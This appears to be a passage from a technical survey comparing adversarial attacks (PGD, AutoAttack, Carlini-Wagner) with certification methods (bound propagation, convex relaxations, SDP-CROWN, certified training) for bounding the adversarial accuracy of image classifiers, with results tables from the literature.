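Nobody has computed the exact adversarial accuracy of most published classifiers, because complete verifiers are too slow on them. Researchers usually publish attack accuracy instead, and how far it lies above the exact value depends on the attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to train robust networks and to test them, and it became the most popular attack. PGD searches the ball for an image with a high loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack works as follows:

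1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

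In symbols, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾))), where L is the loss and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel is 0.50 in the original image, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. If the random start puts it at 0.53 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.57 and then to 0.61, which the projection reduces to 0.60. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε from the original image.

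An attacker can also restart PGD from new random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that restarts help most attacks, especially against networks trained for robustness.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Suppose gradient steps lead to an adversarial example from a fraction p of the starting points in the ball. Then n random starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, ten starts all fail 35% of the time, and if p is 0.1%, they all fail 99% of the time. For a robust image p is zero, so failures alone can't distinguish it from an image with a small p.

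Mądry and colleagues tried to find out how much PGD misses. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the ball of allowed perturbations until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

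They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. If gradient steps reached such a point from only a millionth of the ball, 100,000 starts would all miss it about 90% of the time.

PGD can also miss adversarial examples when the loss has no obvious irregularities. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images on which PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts failed but an attack aimed at particular wrong classes succeeded. The plotted loss was fairly smooth around all four images.

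### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient also fails if the gradient is useless, as in the flat region of the small network solved by hand earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness, without a certificate, against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially, using a different method for each cause:

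- Some defences first clean up the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker applies the real operation when running the network but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient.
- Others alter the image at random, which makes each gradient noisy. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third type runs the image through a long optimisation loop, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

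Four of the seven defences claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. The new attacks cut their accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defences were tested without any adversarial training that the original papers had added. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same radius, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the robustness claimed for it.

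They also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without access to the gradient beats one with access, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the success rate doesn't rise with the radius, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as sufficient evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't be a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

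### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no tuning for each new defence. They identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD can fail.

PGD can fail when it uses the cross-entropy loss, because every term of the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. With two classes, if the true class's score is 10 higher than the other's, that probability is about 0.000045. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it raises the difference to 1,000 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

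Croce and Hein's alternative loss is a ratio:

−(s_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where s_y is the true class's score. Scores of 10, 7 and 4, with the true class first, give −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplied by 100, they still give −0.5.

Auto-PGD also adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

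Their ensemble, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The following results, in percent, show why combining the attacks matters. The CIFAR-10 radii are 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal, and the MNIST radius is 0.3.

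| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| CIFAR-10, a 2019 defence | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-10, network with vanishing gradients | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| MNIST, PGD adversarial training | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
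| MNIST, certified training | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack found an accuracy of 52.84%, while the original paper reported 52.81% using a PGD attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

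Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved on each network, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), so a later attack can lower an entry.

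Testing with PGD alone can give a much higher accuracy than testing with AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast training method has 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under 50-step PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Many researchers shorten the test to save computing time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 50%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than RobustBench's. The paper argues that comparisons between its networks are still fair because it used the same attack on all of them. That is true only if the shorter attack misses about as many examples on each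 network, and the exact MNIST measurements showed that PGD's error can vary a lot between networks.

Some evaluations deliberately use weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly every network without adversarial training to below 0.1. This choice makes sense for ranking fragile networks, and most of the paper's conclusions were the same under AutoAttack. However, FGSM and PGD give looser upper bounds on adversarial accuracy than AutoAttack does.

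*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests four radii from 1/255 to 8/255 instead of only the customary 8/255. It argues that inflated accuracy figures are unlikely because AutoAttack combines four varied attacks, one of which needs no gradients. This argument is reasonable for defences that only hide the gradient, but all four attacks could still miss the same examples.

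An attack designed for one defence may succeed where a fixed ensemble of attacks fails. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write such attacks. For each published defence, the model must produce 1,000 altered images within the permitted radius, by any method and with unlimited computing time. The score is the defence's accuracy on these images. Returning the images unchanged gives a score of 85.8%.

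### The Carlini-Wagner attack against provably nearest examples

Measuring how much an attack misses requires knowing the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues, for example, computed provably minimal distances for ten MNIST digits, using a small network with three layers of 24 units and a second version trained on PGD examples. For every digit and wrong class, they compared the minimal distance with the distance to the nearest example the Carlini-Wagner attack found.

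The Carlini-Wagner attack chooses x′ to minimise

distance(x, x′) + c · g(x′),

where g(x′) is the amount by which the target class trails the highest other score, or zero if it doesn't trail. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification compared with distance. The table covers only the searches that finished. The last column averages the percentage gap over individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two mean distances.

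| Training | Norm | Finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, smallest possible | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues excluded the second row because only six searches finished. They concluded from the other rows that iterative attacks come close to the optimum, and took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture.

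But 171 of the 360 searches timed out, and the finished ones were not typical. On the ordinary network under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and about 0.078 for those that timed out. The size of the gap for these harder cases is unknown.

Some errors were also much larger than the average. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For one digit, a 9, the gaps on the adversarially trained network ranged from 21% to 47%. When the attack did poorly for one target class, it often did poorly for others. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest example. Taking random steps before the descent helped little, but a small step towards the known nearest example was enough for the attack to find it. Restarts may therefore not fix this kind of failure.

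Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test adversarial training. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This improvement holds against every possible attack. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was an average of 12.8% closer after adversarial training.

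The attack's average gap was about the same on both networks, 12.3% and 11.2% for these 35 searches. If adversarial training had merely made the attack less effective, the gap should have been much larger on the trained network.

How much a 12% error in the distance changes the measured accuracy depends on how many images have a true minimum distance just below ε. At ε = 0.1, an attack that always overestimates the distance by 12% gives the wrong answer only for images whose true minimum distance is between about 0.089 and 0.1. An untargeted attack also needs to succeed for only one wrong class, so a miss on one target often doesn't matter, though this is less reassuring because the failures are correlated.

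### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues tested how PGD performs near the edge of the ball. They took the four small MNIST networks from certified training, for radii of 0.1 to 0.4, and grouped the images that had adversarial examples by distance to the nearest one, in steps of 0.01. They then ran PGD on each image from a single random start.

PGD nearly always succeeded when an image's nearest adversarial example was close, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance to that example approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues had expected a decline, because an image whose nearest adversarial example is farther away usually has fewer of them within the ε-ball, so fewer starting points lead to one. At any given distance well below ε, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger radii.

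They point out that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust, by training it so that as many images as possible have their nearest adversarial example just inside ε. Ordinary adversarial training might do some of this by accident, since its loss falls whenever PGD fails to find an adversarial example, whether or not one exists.

An attack with one random start is weak by later standards. Before counting an image as robust, AutoAttack makes 19 gradient-based runs of 100 steps each and 5,000 random-search queries. The size of the drop that Tjeng and colleagues measured therefore doesn't apply to stronger attacks.

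Their data also can't show how much restarts would help, because they ran PGD from only one start per image. Suppose PGD succeeds on 30% of the images in some group. If each start has an independent 30% chance of succeeding on each image, at least one of ten starts would succeed on about 97% of them. But if every start succeeds on the same 30% of images and fails on the rest, restarts would add nothing.

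### E-Globe

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compares PGD with the smallest margin instead of the smallest distance. The verifier, also called E-Globe, computes lower bounds on the margin with bound propagation and upper bounds with a nonlinear program in place of PGD.

The program writes the input z of each unstable ReLU as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and p · q = 0. The unit's output is p. If z = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0, and if z = −2, then p = 0 and q = 2. This describes the ReLU exactly and needs no binary variables. Apart from small numerical tolerances, every solution corresponds to a real input, so its margin is a valid upper bound on the smallest margin. But the solver only finds a local optimum, so a positive margin doesn't prove an image robust any more than a failed PGD attack does.

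Li and colleagues ran both methods on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 57% accuracy on unperturbed images. They computed the true minimum with a mixed-integer program.

| Radius | Method | Images with a bound | Mean gap to the smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | PGD | 21% | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | E-Globe | 100% | 0.0005 |
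| 0.03 | PGD | 42% | 0.204 |
| 0.03 | E-Globe | 100% | 0.003 |

E-Globe's bounds are far tighter than PGD's, but the comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues treat PGD as giving no bound when it finds no counterexample, although the margin at any permitted image is a valid upper bound. They don't report how many steps or restarts PGD used, and its average of 0.002 seconds per image suggests few of either. Many of the mixed-integer runs also reached their 2,500-second limit, so some of the reference values may not be true minima.

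The gaps are also weak evidence about accuracy. If PGD finds a margin of −0.1 and the true minimum is −0.3, the gap is 0.2, but PGD has already shown that the image is not robust. PGD gives a bound only where it finds a counterexample, so its average gap apparently comes entirely from such images. E-Globe can improve on PGD's upper bound on accuracy only by finding counterexamples that PGD missed, and the average gap doesn't measure how often that happens.

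E-Globe's bounds get looser at larger radii. On ten MNIST images, the mean gap was 0.0004 at ε = 0.01 and 0.43 (about 4% of the minimum margin) at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, each bound took 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for the mixed-integer program.

### Are strong attacks close enough?

There is a good case for relying on strong attacks in practice. The Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 12% of the smallest ℓ∞ distance on average, and plain PGD was within one percentage point of the exact accuracy for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The best evidence for AutoAttack is the MNIST network from certified training in the last row of its table. At ε = 0.3, AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96% on that network's adversarial accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound of 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates the exact value by at most 0.64 points, whereas the originally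 reported 96.38% was at least 2.42 points too high.

More computation also seems to improve attacks only slightly on some networks. PGD with 180 restarts and AutoAttack search in different ways, yet the accuracies they give for the same CIFAR-10 network differ by only 0.03 points. An error of a point or so would hardly matter to someone choosing between two defences that are ten points apart.

But researchers have checked this closeness only where exact or nearly exact answers exist. Most of the networks in these cases are small or were trained in ways that made them easier to verify. Other cases include binarized networks, whose weights take only two values, and test problems with planted counterexamples. None of these is a random sample of the networks for which people publish attack accuracies.

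Agreement between attacks doesn't prove that their upper bound is the exact adversarial accuracy either. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, both versions of Auto-PGD gave 90.57%, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, then reduced the bound to 88.56%.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a defence exactly on a small problem, assuming that one that fails on large datasets would probably fail on a small one too. This is a sensible way to catch bad defences, but less useful for estimating how much an attack misses. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, it was usually the weakest of the four attacks against adversarially trained networks. If the ranking of the attacks changes that much between datasets, how much each one misses may change too.

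The highest AutoAttack figure in those tests for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 59.53%. FAB and the two versions of Auto-PGD each gave between 59.5% and 61.8% for that network, so its true accuracy may well be close to 59.53%. But the attacks prove only that it is no higher, and they give no lower bound above zero.

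## Evidence from certificates: lower bounds on adversarial accuracy

Unlike an attack, a certificate gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. Most certificates come from incomplete verifiers. The ones slower than interval arithmetic usually give tighter bounds, but they need vastly different amounts of computation.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation replaces every unstable ReLU with a straight line. The margin then becomes a linear function of the pixels, and the formula for linear classifiers gives its minimum over the ball. The verifier works backwards from the output:

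1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a line that keeps the result a valid lower bound. If its weight in the sum is positive, the line must lie below the ReLU, and ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. If the weight is negative, use the upper side of the triangle.
3. Write each z in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
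4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixels are left.
5. Take the value of this linear function at the original image and subtract ε times the norm of its coefficients. This is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ ball and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 ball.

The choice of α can decide whether the proof succeeds. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5 for the margin 0.5 + ReLU(t) − t with t between −1 and 1, although the true minimum is 0.5. Replacing ReLU(t) with αt gives 0.5 − (1 − α)t, whose minimum is α − 0.5. Setting α = 0 gives −0.5 again, but any α above 0.5 proves the input robust, and α = 1 gives the exact minimum. The verifier α-CROWN tunes these slopes for each image by gradient steps.

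The method also needs bounds on the input of every hidden unit, which it computes by running the same backward pass with that unit's input in place of the margin. These computations run well on graphics processors. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that bound propagation can handle networks with millions of units.

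### Dual bounds and semidefinite relaxations

Dual bounds can be computed without solving a linear program. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual program that maximises another, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum. In the toy example, α acts as a dual variable. Each value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, and the best of these, 0.5, equals the minimum of the linear program with triangles. A verifier can therefore stop early, or guess the dual variables, and still have a valid proof if the bound is positive. Kolter and Wong's certificate works this way, computing its dual variables in a backward pass through the layers.

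Semidefinite relaxations, which represent products between units, are usually tighter and much slower. Maleki and Adibi report times of about 35 minutes per wrong class, or 329 minutes per image, on an MNIST network with only 500 hidden units. The same paper's table for a single digit gives similar numbers in seconds, so the unit is uncertain. Chiu and colleagues consider these relaxations impractical above about 10,000 units.

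### A low figure has two possible causes

A certificate can fail because the image is not robust or because the bound is loose, and both cases can produce the same bound. The small network from earlier has margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Triangle bounds give −0.5, but the true minimum is +0.5, so the input is robust. A linear classifier with margin 0.5 − x₁ on the same square also gets a bound of −0.5. That bound is exact, because the margin is −0.5 at x₁ = 1, so this input is not robust.

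The same thing happens to whole test sets. Maleki and Adibi compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1, one trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with a linear-programming bound.

| Training | Linear-programming certificate | Semidefinite certificate | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear-programming bound | 82% | 88% | 88% |

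The first network's adversarial accuracy on these images is between 88% and 90%, and the second's is exactly 88%. Yet the linear-programming certificate gives the second network a lower bound almost twice as high as the first's. This 40-point difference comes entirely from how well the certificate suits each network. Each image took several hours, so the sample must have been small and the values for the full test set could differ by several points, but that doesn't affect the comparison between certificates.

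### Certified distances against true distances

Tjeng and colleagues measured the looseness directly on small MNIST networks not trained for certification. For 100 test images, they computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with a given wrong label. They compared it with the distances certified by four incomplete methods, three from Weng and colleagues and one from Kolter and Wong. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified distance was on average less than half the true one. The gap was wider for deeper networks.

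Loose certificates can put certified accuracy far below exact adversarial accuracy. If a verifier certified exactly half the true distance for every image, its certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 would equal the exact adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2. A network could then resist every perturbation of up to 0.1 on every image and still have a certified accuracy of zero at that radius.

The loss in accuracy depends on how many images have true distances between ε and 2ε. For the adversarially trained network with two layers of 200 units, the earlier certificate was a dual bound. It was less than six percentage points below the exact adversarial accuracy, even though the network was not trained with it.

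### The convex relaxation barrier

A fast bound can be loose either because the algorithm does not find the best bound that its relaxation allows or because the relaxation itself is too loose. More computing time helps only in the first case. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, set out to measure how much of the looseness extra computing time could remove.

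Salman and colleagues first showed that the linear-programming verifiers they knew of, including those that work with the dual, all fit into one framework. Each method replaces every nonlinear unit separately with a convex set. For a ReLU, the tightest such set is the triangle. No method in the framework can do better than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable unit and the best bounds the framework can supply on each unit's input. They call this limit a barrier.

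The small network illustrates the barrier. Let the constant in its margin be c instead of 2.5. The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2, so the input is robust whenever c is greater than 2. Under the triangle relaxation, however, the sum can reach 3, so the linear program proves robustness only when c is greater than 3. For any c between 2 and 3, the input is robust, but no method subject to the barrier can prove it, whatever slopes or dual variables it uses.

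Salman and colleagues then computed the best bound in the framework for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, some normally and some for robustness. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The optimal bounds did not significantly reduce the gap between the existing fast verifiers and PGD, so a better algorithm for the same triangle relaxation would have gained little over the fast methods.

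PGD's error could explain part of the remaining gap. But the relaxation must account for much of it on networks like those Tjeng and colleagues tested, because their comparison used exact distances and also found a large gap.

The barrier applies only to methods that treat each unit separately and use only the range of its total input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time but uses a tighter set than the triangle. Its fast propagation algorithm proved more than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. The inequalities that made splitting unnecessary in the small network are tighter in the same way, because they use the limit on x₁ as well as the range of each sum. Constraints on several units together, semidefinite relaxations, and splitting into cases can also overcome the barrier.

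### Better bounds for ℓ2 perturbations

Chiu and colleagues' verifier, affine-image SDP-CROWN, shows how much a better relaxation can still change a certified lower bound. It is designed for ℓ2 perturbations. Ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds for these because it records only a separate interval for each unit's input, and together the intervals form a box. If the true set of inputs to a layer of n units is a ball, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 units.

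Suppose that the input (x₁, x₂) of the small network lies in a disc of radius 1 instead of a square, and that c = 2.2. The pair (z₁, z₂) = (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) then lies in a disc of radius √2. Bound propagation encloses this disc in a square with z₁ and z₂ each between −√2 and √2, and the triangle gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + √2/2. Adding the limits for the two units gives

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41,

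so the lower bound on the margin is about −0.21. But ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and in a disc of radius √2 the sum |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. The constant √2 can therefore be replaced by 1, which gives a sum of at most x₁ + 1 ≤ 2 and a margin of at least 0.2. This is the exact minimum, and the lines have the same slopes as before. Only the set on which they have to be valid has changed.

The original SDP-CROWN (2025) uses this idea with ellipsoids whose axes line up with the units. Such an ellipsoid fits poorly when a layer's weights tilt and flatten the true set. For example, if z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, the two values are always nearly equal, so a disc of inputs becomes a thin ellipse along the diagonal. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

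The new method also describes the tilted set as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. This description is exact for the first layer. In later layers, the errors come from the set carried forward. It also optimises the slopes freely, whereas the older version takes them from α-CROWN.

Treating the tilted set exactly would require an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of a big matrix, which means solving a semidefinite program at every step. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler condition, in which they add each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries, with adjustable scaling factors. The largest of these sums is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so the resulting bound is valid, though somewhat looser.

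They tested the method on five networks trained without a limit on how sensitive the output can be to the input. The next table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy under PGD in the last column. β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, and BICCOS also adds inequalities. The methods that use branch and bound had 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN, 2025 | New bounds | New bounds, branch and bound | PGD |
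|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5% | 24% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (A-Adv) | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
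| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 0.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Compared with the best earlier result in each row, the new bounds raised certified accuracy on the same networks by 17 to 57.5 points without branch and bound, and by 27 to 63.5 points with it. α-CROWN certified no images on the adversarially trained MNIST network, but this was not a sign of fragility, since the new method shows that at least 96.5% are robust.

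The remaining gap to PGD is 2 points for that network and 11 to 14.5 points for the other four. Nobody knows yet how many of the images in these gaps are robust. All the figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test images per network, so an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The methods presumably ran on the same images, which would make the differences between their results more reliable than the individual accuracies.

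Chiu and colleagues also tested nine networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the product of all the layers' constants bounds how far the network's output can move when its input changes. On a large convolutional MNIST network, this calculation certified 77% of the images in one second each, while BICCOS used its full 150 seconds per image and certified none. The new method certified 82.5%, and accuracy under PGD was 84%. For a smaller MNIST network, the certified and PGD figures were both 84.5%, so this is the exact adversarial accuracy on those test images.

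### Why certified training narrows the bracket

The bracket can also be narrowed by changing the network. The quantity that robust training would ideally minimise is the worst loss over the ball, but computing it is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training minimises the left side of the following chain instead, and certified training the right side:

loss at the attacked image ≤ worst loss over the ball ≤ loss computed from the verifier's bounds.

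A network can often represent the same function in a form that is easier to certify. The toy margin 0.5 + ReLU(t) − t equals 0.5 + ReLU(−t) for every t, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 for the first form and 0.5, the exact minimum, for the second. Training that includes the interval bound in its loss favours weights that give the easier form. When training cannot find such a form, it can improve the bound only by changing the function, for example by making the network less sensitive to its input, which may reduce ordinary accuracy.

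Oddly, the loosest bounds have worked best for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this to their smoothness, because a tighter relaxation can make the loss jump when the weights change slightly. Training on interval bounds alone still costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so recent methods add only a small amount of the interval loss to an adversarial one:

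total loss = (1 − w) × adversarial loss + w × interval loss.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values of w between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, at ε = 1/255. As w fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply. The setting with the highest certified accuracy therefore didn't have the strongest interval bounds. The final measurement uses a branch-and-bound verifier, which certifies many images that interval arithmetic can't.

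### The remaining gaps on CIFAR-10

Two papers from 2026 use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In both, the teacher is trained with ordinary adversarial training and has the same architecture as the student. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains the student so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the clean image. CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, instead matches the activations just before the last layer. CC-Dist builds on CC-IBP, an earlier method that doesn't use a teacher. Both papers measured accuracy under AutoAttack and certified the networks with complete verifiers under a time limit.

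| Network | ε | Ordinary | AutoAttack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CC-Dist teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | about 72 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 |
| AD-CERT teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42 |
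| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| CC-Dist teacher | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | about 42 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% | 1.17 |

The rows for CC-Dist and CC-IBP are averages over six training runs. The teachers' certified figures are rougher because Melis and colleagues tried only ten images per teacher, with 1,000 seconds for each. They proved none of the images robust, which alone would be compatible with a certified share of up to about 26%. The CC-Dist figures cover 500 images and are much stronger evidence that verifiers can certify almost no images on such networks.

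For the teachers, the attack and the certificate barely narrow the range in which exact adversarial accuracy can lie. Certified training reduces the gap between the two bounds to between 3 and 6 points at ε = 2/255 and to about one point at 8/255, but it also lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. The AD-CERT student's ordinary accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's at the smaller radius and almost 20 points below at the larger one.

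Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy far less on MNIST. AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is within 0.6 points of its teacher's at both radii. At ε = 0.1, its adversarial accuracy is between 98.53% and 98.55%, a gap of two images in 10,000. The first network with an exact adversarial accuracy at that radius had 95.62%. At ε = 0.3, the range is 93.98% to 94.64%, compared with an exact 74.21% for the small certified network measured in 2018.

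At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist the higher accuracy under attack, so either could have the higher adversarial accuracy. Melis and colleagues also trained both methods with the same teacher and software. In that comparison, adversarial accuracy was between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT and between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-Dist. CC-Dist's adversarial accuracy could therefore be up to 4.8 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's or up to 8.6 points lower. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-Dist.

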